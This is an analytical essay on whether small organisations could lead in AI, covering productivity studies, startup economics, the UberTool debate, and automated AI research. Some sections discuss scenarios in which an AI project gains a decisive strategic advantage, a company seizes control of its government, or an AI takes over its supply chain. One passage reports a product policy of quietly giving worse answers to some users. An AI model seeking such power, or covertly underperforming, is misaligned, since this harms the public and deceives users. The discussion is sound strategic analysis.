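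AI helped both experienced and inexperienced staff, while working with a partner clearly helped only experienced staff. Among staff who regularly worked on new products, a partner raised the quality of proposals by 0.31 standard deviations, and AI raised it by 0.43 for those working alone. Among staff who rarely worked on new products, the gains were 0.02 from a partner and 0.32 from AI. AI also made proposals more balanced. Without it, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff tended to suggest marketing ones, but with it the two groups' proposals looked alike. This is promising for small firms, which can't employ a specialist for every subject.

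Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding proposal, but the same two people could have worked separately and produced two proposals. If each proposal had a 7.7% chance of reaching the top tenth, the chance that at least one would reach it would be 14.8%, about the same as for the pair. The two people would then have to recognise the better proposal, and AI did not seem to help with that. People who used AI picked the best of their own five initial ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI.

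The participants only had to propose a product, not make it, test it or persuade a supermarket to stock it. Most had worked at Procter & Gamble for years, and they used its data on its own markets. The pairs were mostly strangers working by video, so a long-established team might have done better. But GPT-4 is now old, and few participants had much practice with it, so the benefit of AI could be larger today. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and one of the researchers had been its paid consultant, but the researchers registered their plan in advance and didn't tell the judges which proposals were made with AI.

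Like the research on the size of scientific teams, the experiment is evidence about small teams rather than small companies. If one person with AI can do the work of two without it, a startup can manage with half the staff, but Procter & Gamble can also split its two-person teams and work on twice as many ideas.

### Who adopts AI and who uses it most

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026), in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, analysed answers from 672 British businesses, most with between 1 and 250 employees, in early 2026. They found that 54% used AI, up from 23% in the 2023 survey, but only about one in ten had a system tailored to its own needs. Sole traders and firms with fewer than ten employees were much more likely than larger ones to have no plans for AI. Bharier and colleagues add that research elsewhere, including work based on the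 US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, has typically found the same relationship between firm size and AI use.

Surveys of this kind are a poor measure of how much a firm uses AI. A shop whose owner once asked a chatbot for a slogan can count the same as a firm whose staff direct agents all day. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had better data for *How Organizations Use AI*, because OpenAI gave them records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for organisations. They linked a random sample of customers to the accounts of 417 American public companies and compared these with more than 11,000 companies without a subscription.

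The median subscriber had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at the median non-subscriber. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to subscribe, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. The true gaps may be wider, since the researchers included only some of OpenAI's customers.

Among subscribers, however, larger companies sent fewer messages per employee and had a smaller share of staff using ChatGPT in a given week. Chatterji and colleagues did not find a clear difference in messages per active user. Larger companies may therefore send fewer messages per employee mainly because a smaller share of their staff use ChatGPT. Some of the non-users may work in warehouses or shops, where a chatbot is little help. Others may be waiting for permission or training, which a company of ten could arrange in an afternoon.

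This may give small organisations an advantage, but the study can't confirm it because this part covered only publicly traded companies, which were large compared with most businesses. The researchers also looked at 1,764 organisations of all kinds for which they knew users' job titles. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer. The people who decide how to reorganise work are therefore often those who use the tools least.

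Heavy use doesn't necessarily mean good results either. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* that the researchers found no significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how intensively its staff used ChatGPT. The revenue figures predated the companies' subscriptions, so they couldn't have shown a benefit from AI. She also noted that all five researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from Columbia and Wharton.

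The records end in March 2026, when companies used ChatGPT mostly for conversation. By June, Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other long tasks, produced 64% of the text that the two products generated for business customers, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its business customers generate 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical ones. A ten-person firm in that top tenth might get as much output as 83 typical users. But that output includes useless drafts as well as useful ones, and OpenAI earns more when customers generate more of it.

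### More code than finished software

AI has changed work most in programming, where activity has risen much faster than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. Downloads did not rise to match. Besides writing the code, someone has to decide what to build, test it, fix it and get people to use it.

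Those steps can limit how much faster coding increases releases. An increase of 180% means writing code 2.8 times as fast. If coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release and the other 64% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77% of the original time, so the same people can release 30% more. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. Coding's share of the work varies between projects, and AI can also help with testing.

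The other steps are harder for some organisations than for others. A small team can often decide in a single conversation what to build, while a product manager at a bank may need approval from lawyers, security staff and three other departments. If faster coding leaves large companies waiting for approvals, small ones gain. But the bank already has millions of customers who will see the new feature the next time they log in. Downloads probably rose less than releases because people have limited time to try new software, and that limit favours companies that already have users.

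### One engineer and a whole program

Bun is a popular program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In 2026 one engineer supervised AI agents as they ported it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Engineers usually dread such projects because a team can spend a year or more rewriting a large program and end up with the same features and new bugs.

The Bun port shows that one person can direct work on a scale that used to need a team, but the task was unusually well suited to AI. The old program defined what the new one had to do, and its large test suite could reveal where the two behaved differently. Agents could therefore find and correct many of their own mistakes without asking the engineer. Someone building a new product has no finished version to compare it with, and may not learn that the idea was bad until the product fails to sell.

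The case also leaves out the years of work that made Bun worth porting. Its developers had already designed it, written its tests and attracted users. A port can make a program easier to maintain, but it doesn't create a new one.

Like the Procter & Gamble experiment, the Bun port is good evidence about small teams but much weaker evidence about small companies. The engineer did not work for a small organisation, as Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and supplied the model for the port. An independent developer would have had to pay for each of the agents' requests and depend on the supplier's terms.

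A small firm has the best chance of copying the result where a computer can check the work cheaply. A mathematician with a good model can search for a proof and have another program verify every step, and an engineer can test thousands of designs for a part in simulation. Neither needs existing customers. Drug design suits small firms less well, because a computer can suggest a molecule but only expensive trials can show it is safe.

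### Very small companies with large revenue

Sam Altman has predicted that AI will produce one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an early attempt at a business run by AI, a small shop that Anthropic let Claude manage in 2025. Claude made some comically bad decisions, and the shop made no profit. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the failure is weak evidence of what they could do now.

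Some very small companies reached high valuations before today's AI existed. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had 55 when Facebook agreed to buy it for about $19 billion in 2014. Neither earned much at the time. Facebook was paying for their users, and a few engineers could serve them all because software costs so little to copy.

Revenue is a harder test, and some AI startups have passed it. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue with about 20 employees, or about $5 million per employee. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income projected over a year, not money already earned. A firm like Anysphere also pays much of its income to the developers of the models it uses, and its headcount doesn't include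 the people who build those models.

Large companies can also have high revenue per employee. Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion over twelve months is about $6.6 million for each of its 5,300 employees. It too spends much of this, in its case on compute. These figures suggest that selling AI brings in a lot of money per person at companies of any size. They are weaker evidence that a small company in another industry could do the same just by using AI.

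Anysphere grew, and by November 2025 it said it had more than 300 employees and over $1 billion in annualised revenue. Lovable, a three-year-old Stockholm company whose product lets people create software by describing it, raised $400 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $13.3 billion. Forlini reported that it planned to spend part of the money on more staff. Other founders sell early. The website company Wix bought Base44, a six-month-old competitor of Lovable with eight employees, for about $80 million in June 2025.

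Less famous firms show a similar pattern. In the British survey, about 3.5% of the businesses using AI, or roughly a dozen, said that it performed at least as many tasks as their people did. These tended to be small, fast-growing firms, and they expected to hire. They are too few to prove much, but Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning which found that startups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. AI seems to let a company do more before it needs more people. It still has good reasons to hire once it has customers to look after and rivals copying its product, so a firm that takes the lead in using AI with ten employees may soon have more.

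## Whether a small group could improve its own tools faster than the world

A ten-person firm that uses AI well may overtake larger rivals, but it rents its tools from a developer that offers them to everyone. It would be in a much stronger position if it could repeatedly use its tools to make better ones and keep them all to itself. If each round of improvement came faster than the last, even a firm this small might outgrow the rest of the world.

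### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

In November 2008, Robin Hanson imagined a company that could improve its own tools faster than the rest of the world, and called it UberTool, in posts later collected in his book with Yudkowsky. People use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. Better computers help engineers design better chips, which go into better computers. Hanson thought that a tight circle could set off a burst of rapid improvement, but that most bursts soon ran out. By his count, at most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

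UberTool plans to spend millions of dollars pushing a set of tools through such a burst. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers. Once its costs are low enough, it intends to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to judge this plan as venture capitalists. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, so he wanted to know what evidence could establish that chance.

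Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people think, including about how to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson argued that these conditions were close to ideal for an UberTool, because Engelbart had a skilled team and had understood the most powerful invention of his century years before most people. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

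Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software, because good tools also need many small improvements from a large community. Engelbart is only one case, though, and he showed his work to the public instead of keeping it secret. His experience is better evidence about whether computer tools greatly speed up toolmaking than about whether a secretive company could stay ahead.

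Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. This lead tends to be larger when a few crucial design choices decide quality, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller when competitors buy from one another, share standards or can copy each other's work. AI development meets conditions of both kinds. The transformer was a crucial design choice, but Google published it and its rivals were soon using it.

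### A tool that can think

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool, but he thought this was because computers helped with the wrong part of the work. Most thinking happens in parts of the brain that people can't observe or adjust. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the program can't come up with good sentences or arguments. It would help even less with inventing a better word processor.

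He compared this with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that optimises its own code might become 50% faster, but only once, because greater speed gives it no new ways to optimise. In a nuclear chain reaction, by contrast, each split atom splits more than one other on average, so the reaction keeps growing. If a 50% gain in productivity leads to a further 10% and then 1%, the group ends up about 67% more productive, far too little to beat a world with a thousand times as many people.

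A small company also gets most of its progress from outside. If UberTool makes only 1% of the improvements it uses, a 50% boost to its own research speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Engelbart relied on chip makers for his hardware and a utility for his electricity, and his tools did not speed up progress in either industry.

Yudkowsky thought AI could remove both obstacles. If the tool is itself a mind, improving it can also improve the thinking that produces the next improvement, and the AI can take over work that outside engineers used to do. He gave the example of emulated human brains running at 10,000 times normal speed. In an hour they would have more than a year to work on their own faults, so a team that had them one day before its rivals would gain 27 years of thinking time. He didn't expect events to unfold this way, but used the example to argue that races become less stable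 as competitors do more of their own work, because a slight lead can grow before anyone responds.

Hanson was not convinced that minds were so different from other tools. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic* (2008), he asked whether an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He argued that many inventions open up new things to improve, yet growth rates have very rarely changed. This is a fair point about the past, but no earlier tool could take over most of the work of inventing its successor. In 2008 there was little evidence either way about whether AI could.

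### Outgrowing everyone else together

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Other companies are also trying to innovate, and they sell their improvements to one another. A project that isolates itself stops others from building on its work, but it gives up revenue it could have used to grow. If better software makes it easier to write better software, outsiders should benefit nearly as much as the project does. Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining that one blacksmith will create it alone.

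Later progress in AI has weakened part of Hanson's case. He saw intelligence as a collection of many well-made parts, each good at certain mental tasks, so a project would have to improve thousands of them one by one. He had worked in AI research for nine years without seeing any choice of overall design make a huge difference. The transformer has since made a huge difference, at least in large models, and language models have improved at a great many tasks through changes to a single training process. But his question about the rest of the world doesn't depend on how intelligence works.

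In his contribution to Grace's post on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That increase would raise the team's output to $10 trillion a year, an eighth of world output, which was then about $80 trillion. Christiano noted that a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, which were spending nearly $2 trillion a year.

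The table repeats the calculation with today's world output of $118 trillion. The ten-person firm's budget is hypothetical, and Anthropic's figure is its revenue over twelve months.

| Organisation | Yearly budget or revenue | Gain needed to equal an eighth of world output | Gain needed to equal all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-person firm | $2 million | 7.4 million-fold | 59 million-fold |
| Neolab | $1 billion | 15,000-fold | 118,000-fold |
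| Anthropic | $35 billion | 420-fold | 3,400-fold |

These gains are relative to everyone else, so they depend on how far behind the others are. A 10,000-fold gain is about 13 doublings. If the rest of the world follows the same path later, the team has to be 13 doublings ahead at some point, which takes a 13-year lead if productivity doubles every year. If the lead is four months, roughly the recent lag of open-weight models, productivity has to double about every nine days. With the same lead, Anthropic would need a doubling every two weeks to go from $35 billion to an eighth of world output. Christiano thought a jump on the scale his team needed was conceivable but unlikely.

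### Winning without outproducing the world

A reader of Grace's post, diegocaleiro, replied that a project doesn't have to produce more than everyone else. Controlling a well-chosen part of the world, such as the main armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project could also steal wealth faster than the economy created it.

Christiano expected governments to confiscate a dominant AI company's assets before the company could take theirs, because AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting wars, which also take people and equipment. He thought a sophisticated AI might do fairly well against a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked close.

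Another reader, Joshua Fox, gave the example of Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered a large empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that European diseases and many local allies helped them. The Spaniards still won without outproducing the Aztecs or the Incas, but they used ships, steel and guns that a large society had developed and their opponents lacked. Their conquests are therefore a poor precedent for a small group that invents its own technology.

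Christiano thought it more realistic that a resource might suddenly gain value. If AI research went from a small part of the economy to the most valuable part, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The change would have to be fast and unexpected, since otherwise investors and governments would buy their way in first. Much of this revaluation has already happened publicly, as the share prices of AI companies and the spending on data centres show. A small group could therefore gain from a sudden change only if it held something the market still undervalued, such as a method nobody else took seriously.

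### A three-year lead in a faster world

A project might also come to dominate without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's view that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world if it chose to.

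Kokotajlo began with military history, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If history runs 10 times as fast, a lead of three years should give the same advantage, and if it runs 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length. One reader objected that Germany's ability to fight would have collapsed in 1910 without the trade it relied on in 1939. Kokotajlo replied that it would have conquered western Europe first. The reader answered that the German tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't supply enough, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

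In Kokotajlo's model, one project can stay ahead even though everyone else together invents more. All projects can use published ideas, but only the leader can also use its own secret ones, so it always has the most to work with. He thought the leader could protect its secrets for long enough, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors would support a laboratory that sold nothing, as Google's parent company was doing with DeepMind at a loss of about a billion dollars a year.

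Christiano answered that secrecy would cost too much. Companies that sell their technology can spend the money on developing more, so a project that sold nothing would fall behind in compute and everything else it had to buy. Kokotajlo replied that a few years might be enough, and that a government could pay for a secret project by taxing a booming economy. Wei Dai pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works. Leading AI developers now do this by selling access to their models, although distillation lets rivals recover part of what they keep hidden.

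Kokotajlo then found a mistake that none of his critics had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, which puts it three years ahead. If AI helps the rivals discover 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 put the leader less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to keep its three-year lead.

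A leader that makes nearly all of its own discoveries can keep up, because its research speeds up too, but one that takes 90% of its new ideas from public research can't, because most of what speeds it up also speeds up its rivals. A project's chances therefore depend heavily on its share of the world's research. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Only a very large developer could have such a share, so his corrected argument favours large projects over small ones.

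Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but he did not accept that a company might do the same. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that gained control of its government, perhaps through AI-assisted lobbying, instead of fighting it. The company could then win without being stronger than the state, but it would still need much better AI than anyone else had.

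### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky's feedback loop requires automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Both leading companies now report how much of this work their models do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work and set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

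The companies reported these results about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People also had to help OpenAI's intern, stepping in on more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. The share of work an AI leads does not measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

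The gains build on themselves only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether this would happen if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has had to grow to sustain that improvement, using the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort. Software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In Forethought's model, the feedback would then overcome diminishing returns, and the first fully automated researchers could produce far more advanced systems within months.

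Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. After each doubling, the same chips can do twice as much research, so the next doubling takes only 75% as long (1.5 ÷ 2). If the first takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. If this continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, though something would stop the process long before that. If each doubling instead took 2.5 times as much research as the last, progress would slow down. The second doubling would take 15 months and the third nearly 19.

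The example applies only once AI does all the research. While people must still do some essential part of it, their speed limits the whole process. The number of human researchers is also an uncertain measure of research effort. Their compute grew over the same period, so some of the progress that the model attributes to their thinking may have come from the extra compute.

### Experiments need chips

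AI systems doing research still have to test their ideas, and Forethought names the fixed amount of compute as a major obstacle to rapid feedback. If thinking and experiments matter equally, doubling the thinking alone multiplies research output by only about 1.4, the square root of two. Under the earlier assumption that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, each would then take about 6% longer, so progress that had seemed about to explode would gradually slow down.

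This calculation may be too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the compute that many experiments need. But developers still have to test many methods at a large scale. This helps explain why final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate.

More chips therefore let a developer both run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Even without the limit on experiments, a small group would find it hard to stay ahead of a rival with ten times the compute. Suppose the group's software were 16 times as efficient as the rival's, a lead of four doublings. The group could do 1.6 times as much research, but its next doubling would take about five times as much research as the rival's next one, because it has already used up the easier improvements. It would need roughly three times as long to complete that doubling,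 so the rival would be catching up. To match the rival's pace, the group's software would have to be about 250 times as efficient as the rival's.

The calculation assumes that the rival has also automated its research. A small group that automated a year before its rival could make a lot of progress in that year. But the big developers are the ones reporting progress on automation. A small firm that rents its AI researchers from them can't use the latest models until they go on sale, and the developers have long forbidden customers to use their models to build competing ones. The firm could use an open-weight model instead, but that would probably be several months behind.

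Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on other companies to make their chips, and new chip factories take years to build, however quickly software improves. The loop in which they improve their own tools is therefore much narrower than the one Yudkowsky imagined, in which an AI takes over its whole supply chain. This limits how far the leaders can outgrow the rest of the world, but it doesn't help a small group, which needs the same chips and has fewer of them. A method that needed very little compute, like the brain-like learning that Byrnes expects, would be an exception, because a small group could then test its ideas with the few chips it has.

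### A few people in charge of a great many machines

Automated research could also reduce a large developer to a small group of people. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, argues that this could happen without anyone planning to seize power. AI can be much cheaper than skilled engineers, and once it does their work better, keeping them involved may only slow it down. A company that did so out of loyalty or caution could lose to one that didn't. A company might also keep its staff on the payroll while giving all the important work to AI. Sourbut expects senior research directors, executives and closely involved government officials to keep their roles the longest.

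So far the opposite has happened at Anthropic, whose staff grew more than fivefold in under two years while Claude took on more of the work. This is common early in automation, because when a tool makes each worker more productive, it can be profitable to hire more of them. Sourbut doubts this would last long in AI research, because each extra researcher adds less than the one before and capable AI could fill most of the new positions. He is unsure, however, and notes that companies could choose to employ people to check and direct the AI's work.

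If Anthropic had only 50 staff left, its commitments to buy and lease compute would come to about $18 billion per person. It would have about as many staff as Safe Superintelligence but would still be one of the largest organisations in the world by compute. If it then built transformative AI, it would count as a tiny group by headcount, even though it had started with the resources of a very large organisation.

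## What a world led by small organisations might look like

A company with 50 staff and hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing would be small in one sense, as would a neolab with a new method or a ten-person firm that rents its models. The results would depend so much on which kind took the lead that each should be judged separately.

A world led by small organisations could take at least three forms. Many small developers might each build advanced models. A few large suppliers might build the models while many small organisations made the best use of them. Or a few people might run a large organisation in which AI did nearly all the work. These worlds differ in who could stop a dangerous project, who would answer for any damage it caused, who would get rich and how long the arrangement would last.

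### Many developers with models of their own

Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, too much for a hundred small organisations to each do it. That could change if a much cheaper method worked, such as the brain-like learning that Byrnes expects, or if better models stopped bringing much extra benefit and followers caught up.

In this world, no developer could stop another. A government could order a company to withdraw a model, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Fable 5. But it would have to find every developer with a similar model, and many would be abroad.

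Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this is dangerous even if everyone means well. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

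Each actor in their model has to decide whether to do something that will affect everyone, such as releasing an AI system. It estimates the value of the release to the world, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the release is harmful, nobody should go ahead, but an actor with a large enough error in the hopeful direction will think it beneficial. If p is the chance that any one actor makes this mistake, the chance that at least one of N actors makes it is:

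P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the chance is 4.9% with five actors and 63% with a hundred. The chance rises even though nobody in the example is greedy or reckless, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone and a larger group is likely to contain a more optimistic one.

A 1% chance that each actor misjudges a release (p) is a reasonable assumption for a plainly harmful one. When the harm is only as large as a typical error in estimating it (one standard deviation), each actor has a 16% chance of misjudging it, and the chance that at least one of four actors releases it is about even.

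The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but developers' errors probably aren't. Developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire from the same universities. If a hundred developers fell into ten groups, and everyone in a group always reached the same judgement, the chance of a harmful release would be 9.6%. If all hundred always agreed, it would be 1%. Shared errors can also increase the risk, because a flaw in a test that everyone uses would raise p for all of them.

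The number of decisions matters as much as the number of developers. If five large companies each made ten such decisions a year, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one harmful release would be about 40%. A small developer's release adds little danger if others have already released something just as capable. The curse is therefore worst for the first release of a new and dangerous ability.

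Developers who know about the problem can correct for it by working out what they should believe if they turned out to be the only one that thought the release was safe. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an action's true value and the error in each actor's estimate of it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1.

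They could also vote, or agree to follow a common institution. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. A hundred companies competing in a dozen countries would find it much harder to coordinate such a pause. The same arithmetic applies to any agreement that needs everyone's consent. If each of a hundred developers has an independent 1% chance of refusing, such an agreement has a 63% chance of failing.

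*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, objects that people who acted alone have often done great good. One example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who met with hostility when he urged fellow doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might not have helped in the past. They suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse brought the level of such action closer to the right amount.

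Several readers of the post replied that newer technologies can do irreversible harm, which seems to be the decisive difference from older ones. A hospital that tried hand-washing and found it useless could have stopped the next day, but a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. History is therefore a better guide to reversible experiments than to open releases of dangerous systems.

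### What plurality has in its favour

The damage from a harmful release also depends on how well everyone else can cope with it. Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, bases his case for plurality on this in *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect others without giving more power to a central authority.

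He imagines a new virus in the year 2042. A day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and they expect instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility to be published within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Together with air filters, this brings the average number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak shrinks without any central body taking charge.

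Buterin's case for a world of many developers depends on defence being easier than attack, because many independent groups can then live side by side. If attack is easier, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes control permanently.

That balance probably differs between fields. Defending against an engineered virus would require filters in millions of buildings, while an attacker would need to release it only once. Software is easier to defend, because a company can use AI to find weaknesses in its own code before an attacker does, and one update can protect millions of computers. But many hospitals and factories run old software that they rarely update, so they would stay exposed.

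Plurality can also help people catch mistakes. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which many specialised AI services together do everything that a single superintelligent agent could do. Some services develop new ones, while others review designs, test them or look for ways to break them. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it once in a thousand times.

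When any one developer can release a system alone, independent errors make a mistaken release more likely, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If several developers have to approve the release, the independence of their errors makes a mistake less likely, because others can catch what one developer misses. A world of many developers would therefore be safer if they had to check one another's systems before release, though someone would need the power to enforce this.

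Drexler's argument requires different systems, but they could all have the same owner. Google, for example, could run a thousand specialised services by itself. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson points out that Drexler's argument is about how far tasks split into separate pieces, while his own argument against a single dominant AI was about how far innovation comes in small steps. We can't infer from either argument how many companies there would be. Drexler also admits that his services could help people who want to do harm, including by building the dangerous agents he hopes to make unnecessary.

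In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, makes the political case against letting a few private companies decide who may study advanced AI. He accepts that the technology could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants universities, companies, governments and donors to pay for a shared research centre with enough compute to work on leading systems.

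Konwinski's comparison with aviation only partly supports his view. Outsiders do study crashes and publish what they find, but governments decide who may build and fly an airliner, and two companies make most of the large ones. His comparison with the internet has a similar problem. The internet's open protocols let anyone start a business online, but a few of those businesses now own most of the world's AI compute.

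Konwinski concedes his research centre would not match the budgets of the largest developers. He hopes having less money would push its researchers towards methods the large companies overlook. If they found such a method and published it, Google or OpenAI could use it too, so the centre would do more to let outsiders check leading systems than to put a small organisation ahead.

Publishing can also make a race closer. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that openness may stop a small group from keeping the benefits of AI to itself, but may also leave developers so close together that any of them would fall behind by being careful. Suppose a safety test takes three months. A developer four months ahead can run it and still release first, but one that is only a month ahead has to skip the test or lose its lead.

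Even if nobody released anything harmful on purpose, accidents would happen, and a small developer could rarely pay for the damage. A startup with $10 million in the bank can't compensate the victims of a $10 billion disaster. Buterin would start by making users liable, because they decide what an AI system does, but he accepts that some users are also too poor to pay. He suggests that the owners of any equipment an AI takes over could be liable as well. This would give hospitals and cloud companies a strong reason to secure their computers, but it would also make some victims of an attack pay for it.

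Customers would benefit, because a hundred developers selling similar systems would push prices close to the cost of running them, and no founder would earn what the owners of OpenAI stand to earn. This market would last only if extra compute brought little advantage. Otherwise the most successful developer would grow, as OpenAI did, or sell itself to a larger company, and owners of huge data centres would run the same method on a scale the others couldn't match.

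### Many users who rent from a few suppliers

A world in which small organisations lead only as users of AI is closest to the present one. The companies that supply their models hold most of the power to stop them. A supplier can close a customer's account, limit what its models will do or refuse to sell a new model, and a government can reach thousands of users at once by giving the supplier an order.

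Anysphere, whose programming tool Cursor relied heavily on other companies' models, shows how a customer can lose its supply. SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia. SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (Fortune, 2026).

On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI was not confident that SpaceX would keep to the terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed.

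IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the decision as OpenAI using access to its models against a competitor, because its own Codex stood to gain. OpenAI could have had both motives. Cursor would also lose its contractual right to future models such as GPT-6 Astra, although programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts.

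Cursor was no longer a small organisation when this happened. It belonged to a company worth more than $2 trillion, and the two were training a model together. OpenAI has little reason to cut off a ten-person architecture firm. The risk grows as a customer succeeds, because it may start competing with its supplier or be bought by a company the supplier distrusts. But a small firm has less protection than Cursor had, since suppliers negotiate custom contracts with large partners and offer everyone else standard terms.

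A supplier can also give a customer worse service without closing the account. A customer can look elsewhere if a model openly refuses a request, but may blame the task if the answer is only slightly worse. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. It dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem is that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

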